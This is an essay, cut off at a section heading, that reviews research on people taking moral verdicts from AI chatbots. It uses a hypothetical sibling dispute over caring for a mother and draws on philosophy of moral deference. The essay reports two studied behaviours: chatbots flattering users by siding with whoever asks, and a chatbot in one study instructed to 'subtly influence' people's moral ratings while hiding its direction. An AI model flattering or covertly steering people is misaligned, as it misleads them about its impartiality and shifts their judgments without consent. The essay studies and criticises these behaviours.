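People often went along with the actors only in public. When they also wrote their answers down privately, 56 per cent of the written answers differed from what they had just said aloud, compared with fewer than 3 per cent in the AI groups. Venerina and colleagues infer that the actors mostly changed what people said, whereas the AI's reasons changed what they thought. A sister who gives in during a family argument may therefore return to her own view the next day, which is less likely if she has privately accepted a chatbot's reasoning.

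Their evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. The paper's measure of conformity is confusing because it treats closeness to the answers of a control group that heard nobody else as a sign of conformity, when one would expect the opposite. Participants also gave their private answers only moments after their public ones, so the private answers don't show what anybody thought a week later.

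Reasons mattered in the experiment with the robotic voice but not in the one with advice about everyday dilemmas, probably because the voice gave answers that seemed wrong. People can think of their own reasons for keeping a promise to an uncle, but if a machine recommends something shocking without explanation, they assume it has made a mistake. If this explanation is right, reasons matter most when a verdict contradicts what a person already thinks. Those are also the verdicts she can learn the most from, or be most harmed by if they are wrong.

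### Better reviews, same donations

People can change their answer on a rating scale without giving up any money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice changes what people do when money is involved. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Beforehand, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some had no advice. Those who had an adviser were told whether it was ChatGPT or a person, but about a third of those talking to a person didn't believe it.

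People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as much and gave more facts and reasons. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI advice makes no difference compared with no advice is weak, so the study doesn't rule out a small effect.

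The AI's recommendations may explain the result. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the same model directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named a sum, it suggested about £37 on average, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested. It had adjusted to the people it was talking to, and advice close to what a person already wants can do little to change her behaviour, however much she admires it.

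The participants also had no opponent, since nobody had wronged them and the charity wasn't going to object. In a quarrel, an adviser who goes along with one person disadvantages someone else.

### A judge who hears one side

When two people take a dispute to arbitration, they agree on who will decide it and usually promise to accept the result. Both get a hearing, as in Fuller's court, and the arbitrator must have no stake in pleasing either of them. None of this holds when Helen asks a chatbot whether Paul is shirking. Paul hasn't agreed to let the chatbot decide, may not know she has asked, and can't correct what she told it.

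Even if Helen is honest, she may write two paragraphs about the nights and forget to mention that Paul sends money every month. A friend might ask what Paul does contribute. According to the research that Cheng and colleagues review, chatbots rarely ask such questions and tend to assume the missing details and commit to an answer. The verdict may be wrong about her family even if it is reasonable given what she wrote.

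A second problem is that AI systems often side with the person they are talking to, a tendency called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier paper led by Myra Cheng, reports two experiments on how this affects people in a conflict. One used a hypothetical conversation and the other a live chat. In each, some people got a sycophantic AI and others a non-sycophantic one.

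People who got the sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the conflict, by 28 per cent in the hypothetical conversation and 10 per cent in the live chat. This may be because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and included less about that person's point of view, though the researchers only explored that explanation after the fact. Cheng and colleagues point out in their later paper that sycophantic AI can also make people more certain of their judgments without their noticing.

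In group argument, the other person supplies the point of view that these replies left out, as Paul would have done. A flattering verdict can therefore give Helen a reason to skip the argument, and can make her less willing to concede points if it happens.

The experiments compared two kinds of AI with each other, so they show the harm from flattery, not the harm from asking an AI at all. The effect was smaller in the live chat, which is closer to real use. Willingness to repair a conflict also isn't always a virtue. Someone whose partner mistreats her may be right not to apologise, and a good adviser would tell her so.

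In the same experiments, people trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. Maier and colleagues also found that people thought advisers who agreed with them, whether human or AI, were less manipulative. A company that trained its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore have a reason to make it agreeable.

But a blunter chatbot might not stop people from asking for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked to an AI that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one that did neither. People handed over judgments and decisions in about 5.5 per cent of messages to both the affirming and the challenging AI, compared with 4.4 per cent for the balanced one. Perhaps firm opinions of any kind from an AI lead people to ask for more.

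Developers can also make an AI less ready to give a verdict. Chatbots gave fewer ready-made judgments and decisions when Cheng and colleagues told them that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. The researchers also trained smaller models to answer this way and had people compare the new replies with the originals. People preferred the new reply 46 per cent of the time, and chose it 53 per cent of the time when asked which would better help them form their own interpretation. The second figure is no better than chance, so people weren't convinced that holding back the answer would help them.

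### Uneven standards

In Fuller's example, the judge at an agricultural fair hears no arguments but applies the same standard to every pumpkin. AI adjudicators don't always judge by a consistent standard.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 short stories in which the narrator has done something wrong. In one, the narrator runs a small beekeeping business with a partner, spends the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether this was reasonable. They gave ten AI models two versions of each story, one with a male narrator and one with a female narrator, and another AI scored the replies.

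In stories about couples, the models fully blamed male narrators about 23 percentage points more often than they blamed female narrators who had done the same thing. GPT-5.4, for example, fully blamed 90 per cent of the men and 68 per cent of the women. In stories about colleagues or strangers, the average gap was 6 points. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were no fairer. Three human readers, who didn't know the narrators' sex, mostly agreed with the scoring AI when they compared 200 pairs of replies.

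In the stories about couples, Si and colleagues changed the partner's sex along with the narrator's, so the larger gap may reflect models being harder on men, more protective of women, or both. In the other stories, they changed only the narrator's sex, so the 6-point gap is a cleaner measure of how models treat men and women who behave the same way.

The high rates of blame also show a limit to flattery. These narrators were asking for approval, yet most of the models usually told the men that they were entirely at fault. But Si and colleagues had made sure that each narrator was clearly in the wrong, so an AI may flatter people mainly when the case is open to dispute, as the siblings' is.

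Verdicts can also depend on whether a policy is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, who asked six chatbots about policy trade-offs. One was whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would slightly reduce emissions savings. The chatbots supported a policy about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed, but about 34 per cent when it was a new proposal with the same benefits and drawbacks.

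Some preference for existing arrangements is sensible, because change is disruptive and people have made plans around what they have. A gap this large is harder to justify when the trade-offs were otherwise identical. The chatbots showed no clear sign of the bias when people asked about recipes or home heating, so it may not extend to family disputes. If it does, it would count against Helen. She already does the nights, so Paul could describe his position as keeping things as they are, while she would have to argue for a change.

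A related bias in moral dilemmas is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm allowed by doing nothing. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that AI models show this bias more strongly than people do. The models' answers, unlike people's, also depended on whether a question was worded so that the same choice required a "yes" or a "no". Helen could get a different verdict by asking "Should Paul come for August?" instead of "Is it all right for Paul to stay away in August?"

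### Many disputes, few judges

A bias that would do little harm in one adviser does more in an AI system that millions of people consult. Cheng and colleagues warn that if many people take similar questions to the same few systems, the companies behind those systems gain a lot of influence over people's values, and people's decisions become more alike.

Shared mistakes also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose every adviser misjudges a fifth of disputes. If Helen asks two friends whose mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If she asks two chatbots that always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 20 per cent, and their agreement will make her more confident.

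Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. In the study of policy trade-offs, only about 6 per cent of the variation in answers depended on which chatbot answered. This suggests that the chatbots shared the preference for existing policies, though not that they agreed on everything else. All ten models in the study of narrators were also harder on men. Switching to another company's chatbot would therefore give Helen little protection against either bias.

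The direction of the mistakes matters too. If a thousand families consult different aunts, some aunts will favour the sibling who stayed at home and others the one who left. The aunts may be wrong as often as a chatbot, but their errors partly cancel out across society, and people notice the disagreement and argue about it. If the families all consult one model that favours existing arrangements, most of the mistakes will go against people like Helen, and no family can see the pattern from its own case.

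Flattery reduces this uniformity. If Helen, Paul and Nora each describe the dispute to the same chatbot, and its answers favor whoever is asking, they will get three different verdicts. They will still disagree, but each may now think they have an impartial verdict in their favor. A chatbot that ignored who was asking would avoid this, but it would give every family the same judgment, with the same errors.

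### Friends take sides too

A defender of AI adjudicators can reply that the people we usually confide in are hardly impartial either. Helen's best friend also hears only her account, likes her, and wants to stay her friend. In the donation experiment, human advisers challenged what the other person was doing in only 3 per cent of conversations, and the AI never did. But the AI endorsed it in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers.

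Maier and colleagues also think earlier research made people look tougher than they are. The 2025 paper on sycophancy compared AI with human answers that came mostly from Reddit, a discussion site where users expect to argue. Few people would get such frank replies from their friends. The donation experiment has the opposite weakness, because its human advisers were paid strangers who wrote an average of 65 words about someone else's lottery prize. They had little reason to start an argument, but they also lacked the loyalty that might make a friend even more partial. Neither comparison shows how a chatbot differs from the person Helen would otherwise have called.

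Unlike the chatbot, a friend might know Paul, remember what he did when the siblings' father was dying, or have heard Helen complain about him for twenty years. She also has to live with the results if she encourages a family split. But a chatbot can read statements from all three siblings without getting tired or gossiping, and Helen could ask it to argue Paul's side before it gives a verdict. None of these experiments had the parties to a real dispute put their cases to the same AI and read each other's, so they don't show how people would respond to an AI that heard everyone.

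## Can arguing with an AI replace arguing with people?

An AI can do some of what a human opponent does, such as raising objections and replying to answers, and people who argue with an AI sometimes soften their views. But most experiments have measured how much opinions changed, not whether people could argue better afterwards, and few have included a human opponent for comparison.

### The case for an AI opponent

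If people benefit from group argument because they meet good objections, it may not matter who raises them. Suppose Helen tries out her case on a neighbour. He may not know what a night carer costs, and he may keep his strongest objection to himself because he has to go on living near her. An AI knows the standard arguments about what children owe their parents and has no such reason to hold back. If speakers put little effort into their reasons until someone challenges them, an AI that challenges Helen should also prompt her to give better ones.

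Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) add another reason in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. People often resist moral persuasion because they suspect the other person of a hidden motive, and an AI seems to have none, so they may pay more attention to its reasoning. But the paper also gives grounds for doubt, since emotion drives much of moral judgment and people may not accept moral arguments from something they think can't feel anything.

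### A person or GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI opponents. In the study, 900 people each debated either another participant or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. The topics were American political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and each person argued a randomly assigned side. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

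People who debated GPT-4 had 22 per cent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 16 per cent lower to 77 per cent higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive either.

When GPT-4 also had details such as the person's age, education and politics, the odds were 81 per cent higher than with a human who had no such details. The researchers first reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with these details than without them. But in an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that they found a calculation error and that this difference is not significant.

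The trial was a poor test of what a human opponent can add. The human opponents argued randomly assigned sides, so their dissent was no more authentic than GPT-4's. People who faced a human also recognised this only 52 per cent of the time. Helen might respond differently to a person who she knows believes what he is arguing.

People in the trial tended to move towards the side they had argued, except when GPT-4 had personal details about them. Their own arguments may therefore have swayed them more than their opponents' did. A more persuasive opponent wouldn't necessarily have been a better one, since Helen could be right and still lose the debate. No trial has been found that compares human and AI opponents specifically on moral questions, though some of the topics in this one presumably had a moral side.

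### A chatbot from the other party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether it matters which party a chatbot claims to speak for. Each of 1,983 American adults chose a political issue, wrote down their position and had up to four exchanges about it with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican, and agreed or disagreed with the person's position. The baseline was a chatbot that spoke for the person's own party and agreed with them.

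A chatbot from the other party that agreed with people had the largest effect. It narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 5.3 points on a 100-point scale, and people thought the parties' views on the issue were 9.6 points closer. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them narrowed these gaps by 3.1 and 4.6 points, mainly because people felt colder towards their own party and further from its views. None of the chatbots measurably changed people's own positions on the issue.

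At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered the questions again. The effects on warmth and on the perceived gap between the parties were no longer statistically significant. The only effect that clearly remained was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view.

A disagreeing chatbot from the other party is the closest to an ordinary political opponent. It seemed to make people a little warmer towards that party, but this effect vanished when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance. It did get people to argue more, with replies that were longer and responded more closely to what the chatbot had said, each by about half a standard deviation. The argumentative theory predicts something like this, although a long and relevant reply can still contain a bad argument.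 People also rated these conversations 0.7 points lower on a five-point satisfaction scale, and outside an experiment they could switch to a chatbot that agreed with them.

Even the gain in warmth is strange, because a chatbot playing a friendly Republican is no evidence of what Republicans are like. The Democrats who went to Dallas, by contrast, had met real Republicans. Kim and colleagues present the AI as a tool for studying political conversation, not as a substitute for it.

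### Arguing one's own side or the other

People can also use an AI to practise arguing for a view they reject. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of their 527 American participants, 469 argued with a chatbot about a political issue, such as voting by post, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to defend their own view and others had to argue against it. The chatbot always took the opposite side, so people arguing against their own view faced a chatbot that defended it.

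Among people who defended their own view, those who did so with a chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who wrote essays. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the chatbot group would have moved further than a random essay writer about 62 per cent of the time. The chatbot also did more to narrow the gap between how they saw people who agreed with them and people who didn't, but this effect, at 0.33 standard deviations, narrowly missed statistical significance.

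Among people who argued against their own view, the chatbot did no better on either measure than the essay. Across all participants, arguing with an AI did not reduce hostility more than writing an essay, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

A likely explanation is that the chatbot helped when it argued the side that people lacked. If Helen defends herself against an AI that speaks for Paul, she hears reasons she hadn't considered. If she speaks for Paul while the AI defends her, she hears her own case made better than she could make it. People who argued against their own side in a debate with the chatbot reported understanding the other side less well than people who did so in an essay. In these debates, a chatbot that looked for common ground did less harm than one that tried to win.

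The benefits didn't extend to other issues. People's positions on three other issues stayed the same, and their hostility had returned when they came back two weeks later for a session on a new issue. That session doesn't show whether they still felt friendlier towards their opponents on the first issue.

Arguing against oneself may have had a delayed benefit. Two weeks later, people who had done so with the chatbot scored slightly higher than the essay writers on a general measure of perspective-taking. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and only ten essay writers were left by then. They also note that the essay writers had no partner, so the study can't separate the effect of an AI from the effect of having any partner.

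### Persuasion or learning?

Moral judgments can also change in conversation with an AI, and some of these changes last longer than the political ones. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. For the other four, they instead chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

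The chatbot that discussed the acts had instructions to "subtly influence" the person's rating without revealing the direction. If someone had rated an act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating points, such as pressure or a good motive. If the rating was below 5, it raised possible harms and neglected duties.

High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. Average ratings of the acts that people hadn't discussed hardly changed. But some of the lasting drop in high ratings may have had another cause, because high ratings of those other acts also fell over the two weeks.

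The chatbot said much the same things as an honest opponent, who would also bring up whatever Helen had left out. But an opponent is open about which side they are on. If Helen knows that an AI is speaking for Paul, she can ask herself what it isn't mentioning, but if she takes it for a neutral coach, the role these instructions gave it, she may assume that it has told her everything relevant. It also chose its points based on the person's rating and not on the act, so it would defend the manager to a strict participant and criticise him to a lenient one.

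People may still have learned something, since motives and harms are real moral reasons. The experiment can't show how much, because it had no chatbot that discussed the same acts without steering people. Five minutes of thinking about the manager might have changed some ratings by itself. People steered towards leniency didn't significantly reduce the punishment they thought the person deserved, which suggests that the change was shallow. If they had come to see why the act was less wrong, they might have reduced the punishment too. However, Teng and colleagues point out that the instructions targeted only the immorality ratings.

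Lyu and colleagues tested whether such changes carry over to new questions. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with a chatbot, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences.

The researchers used process dissociation to measure the two outlooks separately. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, so a rule against harm conflicts with a concern for consequences. In the other ten, the act wouldn't produce the best result, so the rule and the concern for consequences both count against it. Suppose a woman rejects the act in 8 of the 10 dilemmas without a conflict and in 6 of the 10 with one. Her utilitarian score, U, is the difference between those two shares,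 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Her deontological score is the share she rejects when there is a conflict, divided by 1 − U, or 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

If she later rejects 9 and 3, U rises to 0.6, but her deontological score stays at 0.75 (0.3/0.4). She now gives more weight to consequences without giving less to the rule.

The utilitarian chatbot had roughly this effect, while the rule-based one raised people's deontological scores. The two groups started with similar scores. After the conversations, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But people can also keep a view they adopted on trust, and the two-week test was the third time they had judged the same 20 dilemmas.

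The second experiment, with 274 Americans, is a better test because it included new cases. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory organ donation, limits on gun ownership and legal euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and higher scores went with lower support for 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect on views of the policies.

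Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules become warier of approving anything new. They may be right, but general wariness isn't moral understanding. Someone who understood a rule against harming people would have to work out which policies harm people, and might well support limits on guns. Each participant also heard the case for only one randomly assigned outlook, whereas in a group that included people with each outlook, everyone would have heard both cases.

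### What an AI opponent has at stake

When Helen and Paul argue, both have to find reasons, and each notices if the other avoids a question. An AI nearly always has an answer ready, but Helen can end the conversation as soon as it gets difficult. If she refutes the AI's best argument, she learns something about that argument, but Paul hasn't conceded anything.

She also can't tell much from whether the AI gives way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models debate 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave their verdicts simultaneously and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, and Gemini in 41 per cent.

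GPT-4.1 was far easier to sway when the models took turns. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it straight away in nearly 90 per cent of disputes. If GPT-4.1 went first, the two agreed in the first round only 40 per cent of the time. Models told to prioritise convincing their opponent changed their verdicts less often. These models were arguing with each other, not with people, and newer models may behave differently.

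People also resist changing their minds once they have taken a position, but nobody can set in advance how persuadable Paul will be. Whoever writes an AI opponent's instructions can do that, so its concession may reflect those instructions more than the strength of Helen's case. If Paul gives way, he has to pay for a carer or give up his August, so his agreement is some evidence that her argument was strong enough to overcome his own interest. An AI loses nothing by conceding, and its agreement doesn't provide anyone else to get up at three in the morning.

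The argument with Paul can also change how they see each other. He might respect her more for what she has been doing, or she might learn that he has felt guilty for two years. Spending an hour with an AI could prepare her for that conversation, or it could make her feel as if she has already had it.

### Several models in place of a group

Instead of arguing with one AI, Helen could have several debate her case and read the result. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of models judge moral dilemmas the way human groups do. The researchers had two or three copies of the same model discuss each dilemma for six rounds, then compared their ratings with those the model gave alone.

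Some dilemmas involved harming a person directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. All six models rated such harm as more acceptable in groups than alone, though for GPT-4.1 the increase was significant only in groups of three. The researchers found no significant change when the harm was less direct, such as by flipping a switch.

Some studies have found a similar shift in human groups, and one attributed it to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models' average results partly fitted this pattern, but individual models reached similar ratings in different ways. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when that gave the best result, while QwQ favoured the best outcome more generally. Llama 3.3 also became more willing to accept some choices with the worst overall outcomes, which utilitarians would reject. Someone who saw only the average ratings could wrongly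 conclude that these groups of models are good substitutes for human groups.

Copies of one model also start with much the same information and leanings, whereas human groups gain most when their members differ. Using different companies' models doesn't fully solve this. Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked the disputes that most divided the forum's human commenters, yet when GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini took turns, they agreed on virtually all of them. The order of turns affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, the group cleared the person asking in more than 70 per cent of disputes, but this effect disappeared when Claude went second.

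Developers can widen the range of views in a model's answers by giving it profiles of moral values to reason from. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes one such method, which made the values in the model's answers 13 per cent more diverse and brought them closer to those that people express. Such a model might remind Helen of a consideration she had neglected, such as how a parent's cruelty affects a child's later duties. But its account of why Nora stays away would be a guess, and only Nora could tell Helen that it was wrong.

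## If the AI's verdict is right, what is lost by skipping the argument?

A person who accepts a correct verdict without arguing may not understand why it is correct. Philosophers disagree about how much that understanding matters, and an AI that explains its verdict well could supply part of it. The person also misses an exchange with someone on the other side, and no AI, however reliable, can take that other person's place.

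Suppose an AI adjudicator hears all three siblings, favours none of them and is always right about moral questions. It tells Paul that he owes Helen more than money. Philosophers disagree about what makes this verdict right. Moral realists think that moral facts hold whatever anyone believes, so an AI could report them much as a doctor reports a fracture. Anti-realists think that morality depends on human attitudes or practices. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses an argument that any AI moral adviser implicitly takes one of these positions. If it takes the anti-realist position, people may wonder why they need an adviser.

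Most of the debate about deference makes sense on either view, as long as some moral answers are better than others. But the siblings partly create some of the answers. Who should come in August depends on what they promise each other, so there may be no right answer for the AI to give until they have talked.

### Mill on beliefs that nobody contests

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people need opponents even when they are right. A person who has never had to answer an objection holds a true belief as a prejudice, without knowing its grounds. In time she may also lose its meaning, repeating the words without letting them affect what she does. Mill's example of such "dead beliefs" was the Christianity of his day, whose followers called the poor blessed but lived by the customs of their class. He wrote that teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post" once a doctrine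 has no enemies left.

Mill thought people should know the arguments against their own views, except in mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to say for the wrong side. On moral questions people have to weigh one set of reasons against another, so someone who knows only her own side can't say why it wins. He also wanted her to hear the other side from people who believed it, which fits Nemeth's later findings on authentic dissent.

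Mill's evidence was his observation of Victorian believers, and opposition doesn't always keep a belief alive. Jefferson had to answer Banneker about the equality of all men but went on holding slaves. Mill was also writing about what happens to a doctrine across a whole society. One family that defers to an AI does little harm of this kind, but millions of families that take the same verdict from the same system might. Mill didn't want to preserve errors just so that people could practice arguing against them. He expected humanity to settle more and more questions, welcomed this, and hoped that teachers would find some substitute for the missing opponents.

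### Hills's argument, step by step

Alison Hills made a related argument about individuals in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). It can be set out like this:

1. Someone who defers rests her moral judgment on another person's judgment, and not on the reasons that make it true.
2. Deferring doesn't usually give her moral understanding, because that takes practice.
3. An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
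4. A virtuous person responds to those reasons directly.
5. Adults have strong reasons to aim at actions and a character of this kind.
6. They therefore have strong reasons to work moral questions out for themselves, even when they could defer to a source they know to be reliable.

Hills illustrates the third step with Kant's shopkeeper, who gives the right change only because honesty is good for business. She adds a second shopkeeper, who gives it because someone told him it was right. His motive is better, but his reason still isn't that the money belongs to the customer. Paul would be in the same position if he took some of the nights only because the AI said he should. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* discusses Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", which Paul would not be if he relied on the AI as his compass.

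Critics have disputed several of these steps. The 2013 blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* objects to the conclusion. It argues that if understanding is valuable, people shouldn't settle for an answer without an explanation, but they can accept the answer and keep asking why. Paul could agree now to take some of the nights and then spend the next month working out what he had missed.

In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022), Iskra Fileva doubts that a lack of understanding is what makes deference wrong. People often trust moral intuitions they can't explain, such as their different reactions to versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save several others. Few philosophers object to this trust. If Paul may trust a hunch he doesn't understand, Hills needs another reason why he shouldn't trust a more reliable source.

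### The case for taking someone's word

People defer to others all the time on other subjects, and the philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks morality is no different. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a doctor who asks a colleague to read a friend's X-ray because she fears that hope will affect her own reading. It compares her with a couple, Tom and Sara, who wonder whether it is fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more towards their wedding. The couple will have to pay if the parents don't, so they have reason to distrust their own judgment and ask a friend.

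Sliwa argues that more thinking can make things worse in such cases, because a biased person may find reasons to reject good advice. The research on myside bias supports her. If Paul considered what he owes on his own, he would probably think of more reasons why his money was enough.

Some people are also better than others at seeing that something is unfair, just as some are better at noticing that an email is rude. Hills describes a case from Karen Jones about Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even if he can't see why. Sliwa adds that relying on others like this can help a person get better at recognising such things herself, as a junior doctor learns by asking a senior one about difficult X-rays.

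Another argument for deferring is that it can protect other people. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer. Suppose Paul is right about 70 per cent of questions like this one and the AI about 95 per cent. If he insists on his own judgment, the chance that he wrongs Helen rises from 5 to 30 per cent. Sliwa makes a similar point about a weak swimmer who calls on a friend to rescue a drowning child. It would be odd to worry about whether the swimmer deserves full moral credit, because what matters is that somebody saves the child.

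Sliwa thinks the cases that make deference look bad have other faults. A man who has to phone a friend to learn whether a child's life matters more than his new suit is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance he is right to phone. When a woman asks a friend whether eating meat is wrong, the friend's opinion is poor evidence because sensible people disagree on the question. Fileva replies that this leaves Sliwa with few good cases of deference, since people shouldn't need to ask easy questions and can't rely on the answers to controversial ones. An AI would remove the second problem, but only if people knew it was reliable.

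Fileva defends only a presumption against moral deference, and good reasons can override it. People don't mind if someone lets a friend work out a restaurant tip just for convenience, but they do expect each other to at least try to think through a moral question before deferring.

Both sides mostly compare deferring with thinking alone, but Paul could also argue with Helen. She has good reason to attack his excuses, so arguing with her answers Sliwa's worry about bias without requiring him to take anyone's word.

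### A night in hospital and a quarrel over years

Suppose the hospital calls Helen at two in the morning. Her mother has pneumonia and is too confused to make decisions, and the doctor needs to know within minutes whether her mother would want a ventilator. Years ago her mother said she never wanted a machine to keep her alive, but last month she said she meant to live to see the spring. Helen calls Paul and Nora, but neither answers. She asks the adjudicator which wish should count.

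If the AI is as reliable as the example assumes, Helen should follow its answer, because a mistake could be irreversible and nobody can develop moral understanding in five minutes. Hills can accept this, since she thinks some people should do as they are told. She compares them to drinkers who can't stop at one glass of wine and shouldn't try to copy a temperate person who can. Helen also loses little permanently, because she can ask for the reasons the next day. She will need them when Paul and Nora ask why she made her decision.

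The siblings' dispute about care is different because it will come back in new forms, for example when their mother gets worse or Helen falls ill. Hills values understanding partly because it helps people judge new cases. A perfect adjudicator weakens this argument, since Paul could ask it again each time. But he would have to notice that there was something to ask, and he never wondered who got up at night. Someone who knows *that* he owes more than money, but not why, can't easily tell which changes in the family's life affect what he owes.

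### A verdict with its reasons

Hills's argument is mainly about bare verdicts, and an AI can easily add an explanation. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that being told something can itself be a source of understanding if the listener uses what she already knows to connect the reasons with the conclusion. The paper calls this cooperative testimony. If the AI tells Paul that Helen hasn't slept through a night in two years, he can draw on his own memories of having a newborn in the house.

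People don't necessarily weigh the reasons an AI gives for its advice. Landes and colleagues found that good reasons made an AI's advice no more persuasive, though they did make people rate the AI as more trustworthy. In the same study, absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points away from the recommendation. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise found that adding an argument to the advice made no difference in a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five.

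Reading the AI's explanation might still be enough for someone who pays attention. The French schoolchildren learned about as much from an explanation as from a successful discussion. But they were solving maths problems, and once they understood a solution, they had no grounds to dispute it. Paul could understand every sentence of the AI's explanation and still not know how to answer when Nora asks why the same reasons don't apply to her.

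Reading gives direct practice in only the first of the six abilities on Hills's list, following someone else's explanation. Defending a view makes a person explain it in her own words, and a good objection often presents her with a similar case. Defending a view should therefore build more understanding than reading does, but the experiments on AI advice haven't tested this for moral questions. An AI could narrow the gap by asking Paul to explain the verdict back to it.

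### What Paul owes Helen besides the right answer

Suppose Paul tells Helen, "The AI says I was wrong, so I'll do August." She gets the help she was due, which may be what she cares about most after two years of broken nights. But if she asks him what he thinks he did wrong, he has no answer of his own. She may reasonably doubt that he has understood what happened, and wonder what he will do when nobody has consulted an AI.

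Fileva traces the unease about deference to people's role in a moral community, where they share in what she calls "collective moral governance". In her example, a scholar reviewing a manuscript knows that the second reviewer is a better judge. Copying his verdict might make the scholar's own more accurate but would still be inappropriate. By the same reasoning, Helen is asking for Paul's judgment, so he doesn't answer her by giving somebody else's, even if it is better.

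Enoch thinks deference seems odd because people want moral feelings to respond to the particular thing that is good or bad, not just to the fact that something is wrong. Helen, for example, wants Paul to be sorry that she was alone at three in the morning. Fileva objects that a person can properly judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without feeling distressed. That seems right about strangers, but brothers and sisters usually expect more of each other.

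Answerability also matters when people try to avoid it. Sliwa describes a woman who asks her mother about every hard decision and then blames her when it goes badly. Sliwa says the woman wants someone else to carry the responsibility and isn't really seeking advice. A perfect adjudicator would be ideal for avoiding responsibility, since nobody could fault her for following it.

Who Paul defers to also matters. If he had taken Helen's word that the arrangement was unfair, he would have deferred as Jones recommends to Peter, and Helen might have felt that he trusted her. If he dismisses her complaint for two years and then accepts it from an AI within a minute, he may insult her even if he is now right.

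But arguing burdens the people who are owed something. Helen may be too tired to make her case again, and Paul may be the better talker. Nora might have to describe her childhood to two people who doubt her before they accept that it changes what she owes. A reliable verdict could spare her that. She is probably owed only a hearing and an honest reply, not a debate she has to win. Her siblings could accept the verdict first and then listen to her without making her prove her case.

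### An AI that asks questions and doesn't rule

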